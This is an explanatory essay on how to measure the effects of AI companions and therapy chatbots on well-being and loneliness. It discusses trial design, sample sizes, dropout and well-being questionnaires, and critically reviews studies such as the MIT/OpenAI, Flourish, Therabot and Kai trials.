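The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is to find an effect by chance. Suppose a study measures four outcomes and, for each one, compares each of two voices with text and each of two kinds of topic with open conversation. That makes 16 comparisons. If nothing had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test would be 56%. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison.

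News reports have been slow to catch up. When 404 Media covered the 2026 student trial, it still quoted the March abstract.

Neither version shows whether using ChatGPT was better than not using it. Across all the groups, participants finished the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less. But everyone had a chatbot, so these changes could have come from the season, the holidays or something else. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without AI if they ran the trial again.

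### Why worse outcomes among heavy users don't prove harm

The finding that remained after the revision is that people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. This does not establish that the extra use harmed them, because the trial did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot. The MIT Media Lab's summary describes it as a test of features and types of use.

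Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, which would be reverse causation. The trial found some evidence of this, as participants who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). The link between longer use and a decline in socialising was stronger, at −0.217, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how much people's socialising changed.

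Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, so they were in effect comparing people who began equally lonely. This deals with much, but not all, of the problem. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week. He becomes lonelier, sees less of their shared friends and spends more time talking to ChatGPT. His starting score doesn't reflect any of this, because he filled in the questionnaire before she left.

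People's answers to a questionnaire also depend on whether they are having a good or bad day. A woman who is usually lonely might fill in a loneliness questionnaire after a good weekend and get a misleadingly low score. She then uses the chatbot heavily, as other lonely people do, and four weeks later her score is back to its usual level. In the data, she looks like a heavy user who became lonelier. Averaging two or three measurements taken before the study starts would reduce this error.

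Heavy use could still be harmful, and people may well see less of their friends because they are talking to a chatbot. To find out, researchers need to assign the amount of use at random, for example by limiting half of a group of willing heavy users to 15 minutes a day and leaving the other half unrestricted. The MIT and OpenAI trial provides little evidence about people who talk to an AI for two hours every night, because its participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged under 28.

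### How many people a study needs

A small trial can easily miss a real effect. To compare two equal groups, researchers usually work out the number of people they need from

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The sum comes to 15.68/d². An effect of 0.30 SD needs about 175 people per group, and one of 0.10 SD needs about 1,570. Because d is squared, an effect a third as large needs nine times as many people.

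If the groups in each trial were about equal in size, the student trial had roughly 99 people per group and Guingrich and Graziano's had about 92. By the same formula, trials of that size can reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 SD or more, before any adjustment for starting scores. Neither result rules out a benefit or harm of 0.2 SD, which would matter a great deal if it lasted for years.

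A severe harm to a few people is even harder to detect. If an AI makes 5% of its users worse off by a full standard deviation and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is only 0.05 SD, and a trial would need about 6,300 people per group to detect it. Phang and colleagues make the same point about emotional use of ChatGPT, and encourage researchers to study the heaviest users directly. Researchers should name the subgroups they will study before the study starts, since anyone who searches enough subgroups afterwards will find one that did badly by chance.

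Researchers also have to allow for dropout. If only 37% of participants return after a year, they would have to recruit about 4,200 people per group, or 8,400 in total, to finish with 1,570 in each. A return rate that low is plausible, since Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people for the four-week trial and only 39% completed it.

Starting scores can make the study much cheaper. Most of the variation in loneliness at the end of a study was there at the beginning, and adjusting for it makes the effect of the AI easier to see. If r is the correlation between people's scores at the start and at the end, the number needed falls to

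n × (1 − r²).

If loneliness scores at the start and end have a correlation of 0.7, the study needs about 800 people per group at the end instead of 1,570, and about 2,200 recruits instead of 4,200. In the revised analysis by Fang and colleagues, each extra point of loneliness at the start was associated with an extra 0.86 of a point at the end. If the spread of scores stayed about the same, the correlation was also about 0.86, which would reduce the original numbers by almost three-quarters, to roughly 410 people per group at the end and 1,100 recruits. But that analysis covered four weeks, and people's lives change more in a year. It would be safer to plan for a correlation of 0.5, which would still reduce the original numbers by a quarter.

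This also helps interpret the October result. Each mode in the trial had about 327 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.22 SD without adjustment, or about 0.11 SD with it. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that voice and text don't differ greatly in their effect on loneliness over a month. But the March figures imply that the engaging voice's extra two minutes a day would do only about 0.05 points (0.07 SD) of harm, which the trial could not have detected.

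### Drop-out and self-report

Recruiting more people makes up for the numbers lost to drop-out, but it doesn't correct the bias if those who leave differ from those who stay. If a companion makes 200 of 1,000 users lonelier by one standard deviation (SD) and has no effect on the others, the true average harm is 0.20 SD. If half of the harmed users stop answering the questionnaires, the average among those who remain is 0.11 SD, and if all of them stop, the product looks harmless. Drop-out can also hide benefits, if people who have made friends no longer have time for the study.

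Researchers should keep questioning participants who stop using the AI, since these people are still in the study and may have the most to report. The analysis should count everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned. When people leave the study, it helps to offer them a much shorter questionnaire and to try hard to trace a random sample of them. Researchers should also report how many people left each group and how they had been doing before they left. If the conclusion changes when we assume that the missing people fared badly, the study hasn't settled whether the AI does more good than harm.

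Self-reports can be biased because participants know whether they have an AI, and someone who expects it to help may credit it for an ordinary good week. A user who is fond of her companion may not want to describe it as a problem. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a report on research into Character.AI users, notes that users may also not accurately report what their conversations are about. Researchers can ask permission to analyse the conversations instead. Only the person can report loneliness, though, so it makes sense to use logs for what people talk about and self-reports for how they feel.

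### How long to follow people, and what to do when the model changes

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes in well-being to appear. A month is long enough for some of the novelty to wear off but too short for researchers to see what replaces it. Nearly 70% of participants in their trial had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, so the researchers were partly measuring the effects of trying something new.

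It is better to follow the same people from the start than to compare newcomers with people who have had a companion for three years. Users who disliked their companion or were harmed by it may have left long ago, and the people who remain would make long relationships look better than they are. Researchers should take measurements after one, three, six and twelve months, because changes in mood may show up after one month, but a friendship can take most of a year to fade.

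If a study lasts a year, the company will probably replace the AI model before it ends. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, both ordinary and heavy users appeared sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress. If the company replaces the model in month eight and participants become lonelier in month nine, the cause could be the old model, the new one or the loss of a familiar companion.

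Researchers could ask the company to keep the original model running for participants. The result would then clearly apply to one model, but that model may no longer be available to anyone else by the time the study is published. Alternatively, researchers can let participants receive updates as other customers do, and record the date of each one. Comparing these participants with a group without AI still gives a fair estimate of the effect of relying on that product for that year, including the disruption from updates. I think this estimate is more useful to most people deciding whether to begin such a relationship, since they will get updates too.

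A company could learn more by moving participants to the new model at randomly chosen times over two or three months, and comparing those who have moved with those still waiting. Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it. But the people most afraid of losing their companion might well decline, and the study would then underestimate how much the change hurts.

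## Measuring well-being

The choice of well-being questionnaire matters because an AI can raise a person's score on one and leave their score on another unchanged. For example, students who used a well-being app called Flourish for six weeks reported more positive feelings than students without it, but no less depression or anxiety.

### What each questionnaire covers

| Instrument | Typical items, in paraphrase | Score | What it misses |
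|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood ratings | I feel cheerful right now; I feel tense right now | Often 0 to 4 for each word | How life is going as a whole |
| WHO-5 | Over two weeks I have felt calm; I have woken up rested | 5 items, 0 to 100 | Relationships and purpose |
| PHQ-9 (depression) | I have had little interest in things; I have slept badly | 9 items, 0 to 27, higher is worse | Anything better than an absence of symptoms |
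| GAD-7 (anxiety) | I have been unable to stop worrying | 7 items, 0 to 21, higher is worse | Everything except anxiety |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | My life is close to what I want; I would change little if I lived it again | 5 items, 5 to 35 | Daily mood, and losses the person has got used to |
| PERMA Profiler | I get absorbed in what I do; I feel loved | 23 items, each 0 to 10 | Control over one's own life |
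| Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving | People would help me if I needed it; I am learning new things | 54 items in 18 short scales | Little, but it is too long to repeat often |

These instruments correspond loosely to the three theories of well-being. Mood ratings and the WHO-5 mostly measure how pleasant life feels, which is what matters in hedonism. The Satisfaction with Life Scale lets people judge their lives by their own standards, so it fits desire theories better. PERMA and the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving come closest to an objective list. PERMA stands for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and the Inventory adds autonomy and mastery, among other things.

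Doctors use the PHQ-9 to screen for depression and the GAD-7 to screen for anxiety. Both are useful for noticing harm, but a healthy person may already score 1 or 2, where 0 is the best possible score, and so has almost no room to improve.

With mood ratings, people don't have to remember how they felt. If researchers send prompts at random times of day, the ratings will include the morning after a late night with the AI. Ratings that an app collects during a conversation are much less informative. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial with 45 students, compared a chatbot designed to teach mindfulness with a general chatbot. The tone of students' messages became more positive with the mindfulness chatbot than with the general one, by about 1 SD, but the groups differed less clearly on questionnaires about mindfulness and managing emotions.

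AI companions create a new problem for questions about relationships. Martin could truthfully say that he feels loved, with his AI partner in mind, and his PERMA score would go up. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) compared 467 people who used AI socially. Those with deeper AI companionship reported far more closeness and care, but their loneliness differed only slightly from other users'. Researchers should therefore tell participants to count only people when answering these questions.

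Broad questionnaires can also hide which part of life has changed. *Living with AI Companions*, the panel study of Character.AI users, used the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving and followed up 439 people after about a year. Use that was one SD more intense at the start was associated, through continued use, with scores about 0.03 SD lower a year later, a very small difference. The inventory covers social as well as psychological well-being, so a low total may partly reflect that someone has few people around them. Reporting each part separately would show whether mood and life satisfaction were lower too.

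### Scoring the WHO-5

The WHO-5 has five statements about the past two weeks: the person has felt cheerful, calm and active, has woken up rested, and has had a daily life full of interesting things. People rate each from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and researchers multiply the total by four. Suppose Martin rates himself 4 for cheerful, 4 for calm, 2 for active, 3 for rested and 2 for interested. His score is

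4 × (4 + 4 + 2 + 3 + 2) = 60.

If a man's well-being score rises 16 points after he meets his AI partner, from 44 to 60, he moves out of the range that clinicians usually treat as a reason to check for depression, which is 50 or below. The score does not measure whether he keeps in touch with his family, for example by returning his sister's calls.

### Adaptation

People tend to get used to changes in their lives, good or bad, and drift back towards their usual level of happiness. Psychologists call this adaptation. Anderson and colleagues cite it as a reason to doubt that an AI that gives people momentary boosts will make them happier in the long run.

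Suppose an AI companion raises someone's WHO-5 score by 6 points at first, and half of whatever gain remains disappears every eight weeks. After t weeks the gain is

6 × (1/2)^(t/8).

A four-week trial would find a gain of 4.2 points, but only about 0.6 would remain after six months and almost nothing after a year. Nobody knows how quickly or fully people adapt to AI companions. People don't adapt to everything; long unemployment, for instance, can reduce life satisfaction for years.

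Adaptation can also hide losses. If Martin gets used to seeing nobody, his life satisfaction may return to its old level even though his life contains less than it did. An objective list theorist would still count this as a loss, though a hedonist might not. Someone who has adapted to an AI's companionship may also feel much worse if the provider withdraws the AI, so a score that has returned to normal doesn't show that the AI no longer matters to them.

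Well-being scores can drift back towards normal without any help from an AI, because people often look for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, over four weeks. Their average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10, a gain of 0.20 SD. But the study included only people who completed both questionnaires, and some of the researchers work for Ash's maker. It also had no comparison group, so Ash may have caused the rise, or users may have improved as they would have without it.

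Two of that study's questions are worth copying. One was how many days in the past week people had left home, which doesn't depend on how they feel about the AI. The other checked for inflated self-perception by having people rate whether they had special abilities that others lack, a belief a flattering chatbot might encourage. The average answer to this second question didn't change.

### The smallest change a person would notice

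A large enough trial can detect a difference that nobody would notice in their own life. To find the smallest noticeable change, researchers have people complete a questionnaire twice, some weeks apart, and then say how much better or worse they feel, if at all. The threshold is the average change in score among those who feel slightly better. Commonly used thresholds are 10 points on the WHO-5, 5 on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7. These figures come largely from studies of patients, so they may not suit people who were well to begin with. Where a questionnaire has no established threshold, researchers often use half a standard deviation as a rough substitute.

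These thresholds apply to one person's change, so a smaller average difference between two groups is not a good reason to dismiss a treatment. If an AI raised the WHO-5 scores of one user in five by 20 points and left the rest unchanged, the average gain would be only 4 points, but a fifth of users would be much better off. Researchers should report the share of each group that improved noticeably and the share that got noticeably worse.

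### The Flourish trial

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most favourable evidence about everyday well-being. The researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions either to use the Flourish app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, checks how people feel, talks with them briefly and suggests an activity.

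The researchers measured positive feelings with nine words such as "calm", "cheerful" and "lively". Students rated each from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 36. At week 6, the Flourish group scored 0.33 SD higher than the waiting-list group. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly more in the Flourish group. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

The 0.33 SD somewhat overstates what the app did, because the Flourish group was already slightly ahead at the start.

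| Average positive feelings | Start | Week 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish | 18.93 | 19.38 | +0.45 |
| Waiting list | 18.48 | 17.21 | −1.27 |

The two changes differ by 1.72 points, or about 0.26 SD. Nearly three-quarters of that difference comes from the decline in the waiting-list group. Cachia and colleagues call this buffering, meaning that the app protected students from a fall in well-being during term. If the app caused this effect, it is a real benefit, though a student who benefited this way would feel about the same in week 6 as in week 1.

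There are several reasons to be cautious. Two authors work for Flourish's maker and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and holds shares in it, although authors without these ties led the recruitment and data collection. The students knew whether they had the app, and the trial had no active control, so expectations or routine could explain some of the benefit. Six of the eight main measures passed the usual 5% test, but none would pass a strict correction for making eight comparisons. The measures probably aren't independent, since a student in a good mood is likely to give better answers to most of the questions, so six results favouring the app by luck alone would be less surprising than if the measures were independent.

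### Therabot and a larger trial since

The Therabot trial involved people with more serious symptoms. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 6.13 points in four weeks among people using Therabot and by 2.63 among those on the waiting list. Symptoms remained lower in the Therabot group at eight weeks. Therabot users averaged about six hours of use and 260 messages over the study.

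Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms. That figure measures how much users improved, not how much Therabot helped them. Over four weeks, people on the waiting list improved more than two-fifths as much as users did, leaving a difference of 3.5 points between the groups.

This effect is substantial, even though it is below the 5-point threshold for one person. If individual changes follow a bell curve with an SD of 6 points in both groups, about 57% of people with Therabot would improve by at least 5 points, compared with 35% of those without it. Roughly one extra person in every four or five would notice an improvement because of the chatbot.

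In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues report a larger trial of Kai, a chatbot people use through WhatsApp or iMessage. In 2025, they randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Compared with the waiting list, Kai users scored 2.15 points better on the GAD-7 (anxiety), 1.99 on the PHQ-9 (depression) and 9.16 on the WHO-5 (well-being). Only the WHO-5 difference comes close to the threshold for a noticeable change.

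*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on 977 students from what appears to be the same trial. Kai users improved by about 1 point on each symptom scale, while students on the waiting list got worse by about 1 point. Comparing only Kai users before and after would have missed about half the benefit, whereas the same method would have exaggerated Therabot's benefit.

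The advantage in well-being showed no sign of fading three months after the programme ended, when it was 10.46 points, but only 64% of the students were still answering by then. Kai's advantage over group therapy is less impressive because this was probably a weak form of therapy for anxiety. The groups had about 20 members each, and their anxiety rose as much as it did on the waiting list. The researchers ran the trial in collaboration with Kai's maker, although an assistant with no ties to the company randomly assigned the students.

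Smaller trials have been less encouraging. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of the chatbot Wysa among 76 patients waiting for talking therapy in London. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it, but 30 patients dropped out, so the result is very uncertain. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. The therapy chatbot did somewhat better on depression and anxiety, but there was no significant difference between the groups, and Kuta and colleagues think a larger, longer trial is necessary.

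### Why these results don't carry over to open-ended companions

Van Swearingen and colleagues list three features of a purpose-built mental health system. Its developers adapt the model to mental health problems, add and test safeguards for those problems, and reward the model during training for improving people's health, not only for use or satisfaction. Therabot's developers, for example, trained it on expert-written simulated therapy sessions. Licensed clinicians review messages that Kai flags as high-risk, and they can contact the user.

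Flourish didn't need a special model. It ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and the MIT and OpenAI trial also used GPT-4o. Flourish stands out mainly for what its chatbot encourages people to do. Students used it for roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week, and its suggestions included complimenting someone, having a meaningful conversation and going for a walk. Cachia and colleagues suspect that these real-life activities helped to reduce loneliness, but they didn't test the app without them. Flourish also has streaks, badges and optional reminders, so features that bring people back to an app can serve a good purpose if the app is useful.

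An open-ended companion has no such programme, and its user may only want company. Companion chatbots can be highly engaging, but nobody trains or evaluates them for treating clinical symptoms, according to the paper on the Therabot trial. The trials also recruited students or people with symptoms, most of whom presumably hoped to feel better, rather than people who had fallen in love with an AI.

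Lonely students gained the most from Kai. They spent about two hours a week with it, twice as long as the least lonely, and students who sent more messages improved more. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, heavier users did worse. Neither trial assigned the amount of use at random, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that an hour with a companion has the same effect as an hour with Kai.

Sessions with purpose-built systems aren't always short, either. The median Ash user logged about 84 minutes a day over four weeks, though this includes some time when the app was open but idle. The evidence on that level of use comes from the study that had no comparison group.

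More direct tests of general conversation have been disappointing. In the four-week experiment by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, relationship-seeking AI did not improve well-being, and Anderson and colleagues cite a trial in which people readily took an AI's personal advice without becoming happier. No trial of a purpose-built chatbot has lasted for the years that many people have spent with an AI companion. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with students, the longest programme lasted about 16 weeks.

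### Which questionnaires to use, and when

The WHO-5 is the best main measure for most studies. It takes about a minute, has a usable threshold for noticeable change, and leaves room for healthy people's scores to rise. Researchers should pair it with the Satisfaction with Life Scale, because someone can feel cheerful most days and still regret how they are living. The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 are useful mainly for detecting harm. Of the two broad questionnaires, the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving is better for studying AI companions because it measures autonomy. Using it two or three times a year is enough.

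| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Twice before the AI arrives, at least two weeks apart | WHO-5, Satisfaction with Life Scale, PHQ-9 and GAD-7, with the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving on one occasion |
| Months 1 and 3 | WHO-5, PHQ-9 and GAD-7 |
| Months 6 and 12, then yearly | All five questionnaires |
| For one week before the start and in months 1, 6 and 12 | Mood at four random times a day |
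| Two weeks and three months after someone stops using the AI or the company replaces it | WHO-5, PHQ-9 and GAD-7 |

The two-week gap before the start matters because the WHO-5, PHQ-9 and GAD-7 all cover the previous two weeks. It also avoids repeating a mistake in the Ash study, where people could not complete the first questionnaire until after their first session. Both groups should follow the same timetable. If someone in the AI group stops, researchers can give the extra questionnaires to a randomly chosen member of the comparison group at the same time.

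Researchers should ask the questions, not the AI, because some users may not want to tell a companion that they have had a miserable month. The last item of the PHQ-9 is about thoughts of death or self-harm, so someone has to read the answers promptly and be able to offer help. Researchers who can't arrange this can use the eight-item version, which leaves out that item, but they will need another way to notice users in danger.

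## Measuring social ties

Martin might score well on most of those questionnaires and still not have eaten with anyone since the spring. To find out how an AI companion affects someone's social life, researchers have to measure how lonely that person feels, how many people they could turn to, and how much time they spend with others. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same, and much of the apparent disagreement about AI companions comes from studies that measured different things.

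### Loneliness, ties and time with people

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) define loneliness as an unpleasant gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want. Researchers usually measure it with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Guingrich and Graziano used a version with 20 statements, such as "I am no longer close to anyone". People rate each from 0 (never) to 3 (often), so totals run from 0 to 60. A three-item version covers lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated.

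Social ties are the people someone could call on. The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale has three questions about relatives and the same three about friends: how many the person sees or hears from at least once a month, how many she can talk to about private matters, and how many she could ask for help. Each answer scores 0 for none, 1 for one, 2 for two, 3 for three or four, 4 for five to eight, and 5 for nine or more. The maximum total is 30, and researchers usually treat a total below 12 as a sign of isolation.

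Suppose Martin's sister still rings every month (1 point) and he would call her in an emergency (1), but he no longer tells her anything private (0). Two former colleagues text him most months (2), but he wouldn't confide in them (0) or ask them for help (0). He scores 4. If he also counted his AI partner as a friend, he would score 7. This is a realistic worry, because people readily count chatbots this way. *Living with AI Companions* asked Character.AI users how many chatbots they could talk to about private matters, and the average answer was close to two.

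People are poor at remembering how much time they spend with others. *Living with AI Companions* relied on one question about average daily time with people in person over the past week. The highest answer was "more than 3 hours", so someone who went from eight hours a day to four would give the same answer both times. Short daily surveys are better because people have to remember only one day.

Researchers can measure how much people talk without relying on their memory by having them carry a recorder that captures short snippets of sound at random. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of 22 such studies with more than 2,000 participants. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year. This decline began long before people had AI companions, so researchers could easily blame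 AI for it if their study has no comparison group.

The names of measures can cause confusion. For example, the "socialising" score in the MIT and OpenAI trial by Fang and colleagues was an average on the Lubben scale, so it reflected the size of people's networks more than the time they spent with other people.

Researchers should tell participants to count only people when they answer the Lubben scale, as with the PERMA questions about relationships. They should leave the loneliness questions as they are. If an AI has made Martin feel less lonely, that is a benefit, and telling him to ignore the AI when he answers would hide it. Researchers can use the Lubben scale and daily surveys to find out whether a drop in loneliness came from people or from the AI.

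### Displacement and the arguments against it

The simplest case of social displacement is spending an evening talking to an AI instead of going out. An AI can also replace the small favours that keep people in touch. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, argue that this can happen even when people use AI only for practical tasks. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of ringing her mother also misses the rest of their conversation.

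Concern for the AI might also displace human ties. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes apps whose companions appear hurt when users try to leave. A user who feels responsible for her AI may have less care to give her friends, even if she spends little time with it. To test this, researchers would have to ask people both how long they use the AI and whether they feel guilty about leaving it.

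There are two main reasons to expect the opposite effect. One is that people can use an AI to practise difficult conversations. The Association for Psychological Science article describes an experiment in which Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the rest talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI's encouraging manner didn't seem to spoil the real conversation for them, even when it went differently from the rehearsal.

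This is good evidence that an AI can help someone talk to a person, but the AI was given that specific task. The same is true of the Flourish trial, whose chatbot suggested meaningful conversations and other activities. An AI partner that just chats with someone all evening may not encourage them to talk to other people.

The other reason is that AI saves time. If it writes a report in ten minutes instead of an hour, its user could spend the other 50 minutes with friends. We can write the overall change in daily time with people as

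g × s − d × m,

where m is the number of minutes spent with the AI, d is the share of them that would have gone to people, s is the number of minutes the AI saves, and g is the share of the saved time that goes to people. Suppose a woman uses AI for 60 minutes a day, of which 20% would have gone to people. It saves her 30 minutes, and she gives 25% of those to people. The change is

0.25 × 30 − 0.20 × 60 = −4.5 minutes a day,

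or about 27 hours a year. If the AI saved her an hour instead, she would gain 3 minutes a day.

Nobody can observe d directly, since it depends on what she would have done without the AI, but researchers can take the AI away and measure what changes. People should then see more of each other if displacement is the larger effect. If saved time matters more, they should see less of each other and probably work longer. Removing the AI is a poor test of the effects of practice, because someone who has learned how to start a difficult conversation won't forget in two weeks.

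### Relief that lasts an evening

De Freitas and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to one of several 15-minute activities. Participants rated their current loneliness before and after the activity on the three-item UCLA scale, scored from 0 to 100.

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
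| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a human stranger online | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI companion and the stranger each reduced loneliness by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The groups had only 32 to 58 people each, and the researchers excluded about half of their recruits because they failed a comprehension check. Results were similar with those people included. Expectations don't seem to explain the effect, because people expected the AI to help them less than it did.

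The researchers then asked people to talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes every day for a week, while a control group only reported their loneliness once a day. Loneliness was about 6 points lower after each session than before it. But judging by the paper's figures, people's loneliness before each session fell by about 1.35 points a day over the week, compared with 1.42 points a day in the control group. This suggests that the relief from each conversation had mostly gone by the next day.

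De Freitas and colleagues suspect that the control group improved because a daily question about loneliness can itself feel caring. They also found that people were less lonely after a session with the AI than people in the control group were. That comparison favours the AI, since it compares people who have just had a friendly conversation with people at an ordinary moment in their day.

In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave the same model different instructions. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, a formal assistant reduced it by 2.1, and a chatbot that could only help with grammar, sums and unit conversion had no effect. People rated the companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. The researchers conclude that feeling heard is the main reason companions reduce loneliness.

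That is plausible, but the caring instructions changed many things at once, and people who enjoyed the conversation may have rated everything about it more highly. Fortune (2026) quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley, who doubts that talking to a chatbot makes people feel known by another person. Both could be right, because a person can feel that a chatbot has understood what she said without feeling that anyone knows her.

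### A student, a chatbot and a diary

The trial with 296 first-semester students is a better guide to lasting effects. It compared texting a chatbot, texting a fellow student and keeping a one-sentence diary. The students completed the UCLA scale before the study and again on day 15, so their answers didn't depend on having just finished a pleasant chat. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups.

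Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the chatbot, called Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and that both groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day. Students also felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary, according to UBC. This agrees with the earlier experiments. A conversation with an AI can improve someone's mood, but two weeks of daily conversations didn't make these students less lonely.

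Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks the chance to give support may explain the difference. Students responded with more empathy to a person than to Sam, and helping someone else may make people feel that they matter. A more practical explanation is that a fellow student can invite you to a study group. About a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. The trial may have given them a new social tie, which would show up on the Lubben scale but not necessarily on a loneliness scale.

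De Freitas objects in his review that the human pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Meeting in person may have helped the pairs trust each other, and a fairer test would have kept them from meeting. This could explain why texting a student worked so well, but not why Sam did no better than a one-sentence diary. Poor memory might explain Sam's result, and a trial could test this by giving half of the users a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

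The students were also surrounded by potential friends, and most were not very lonely at the start. Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* gives reasons to worry about isolated people too.

The trial by Guingrich and Graziano, which compared a chatbot with word games, lasted a week longer and used Replika, a commercial companion. The researchers used both the 20-item UCLA scale and an 18-item scale of social health, with questions about belonging and satisfaction with time spent with others. They found no overall effect on either scale among the 155 of 183 participants who finished.

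The one difference the researchers found between the groups was that people using Replika reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one week and after two. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.95 after a week, compared with 1.46 for people playing word games. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Replika may have made people keener to see others, which would be good if they then did so, or it may have left them wanting something it couldn't provide. A daily record of whom they saw would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

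The trial also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on people's opinions of an AI's effects on them. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to believe that it had improved their relationships with family and friends, but their scores for social health were no better than other participants'. Some of them may have noticed a benefit that the scale missed, but it is at least as likely that people who liked Replika credited it with improvements it hadn't caused.

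### Following people for a year

Experiments lasting two or three weeks can't show what happens to people who use AI companions for years. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people completed at least one of four surveys and 979 completed all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had recently used a chatbot for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

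Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others over the past four months. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. The second was a broader scale of social connection. People who felt less connected also tended to use chatbots more later, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

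Dunn's explanation is that the broader scale measures something closer to a person's settled view of herself, which modest chatbot use would hardly change. That makes sense, but the scale can detect change, because people scored lower on it four months after a breakup. The effect of chatbots on social connection is therefore probably smaller than that of a breakup, and may be zero. Alternatively, the result for isolation may be partly luck. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory, and a finding that appears on only one of two related measures needs repeating before we rely on it.

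Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small in both directions, and cautioned against calling them a spiral because other changes in people's lives could cause both loneliness and chatbot use. The researchers asked about major events such as moving house or starting a relationship, which helps rule out some of these explanations. It wouldn't rule out others, such as a quarrel with a close friend or depression that developed gradually.

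If chatbots do make people feel more isolated, displacement is an obvious explanation, but Folk and Dunn's measures of loneliness can't test it. *Living with AI Companions* comes closer because its researchers asked Character.AI users how much time they spent with people in person. They surveyed 1,182 users at the start and 439 about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensely by one SD at the follow-up spent about 0.17 SD less time with people, and each SD of time with people went with about 0.14 SD more well-being. Multiplying these gives the indirect effect, the part of the link between chatbots and well-being that runs through time with people:

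−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 SD.

This link is very small, and the chatbot might not have caused it. The researchers asked about time with people only at the follow-up, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen. Someone who moved to a new town and knew nobody would see fewer people, use Character.AI more and feel worse, and her answers would look like displacement. Some of the link is also inevitable, since three of the six well-being questions were about loneliness, belonging and support from others.

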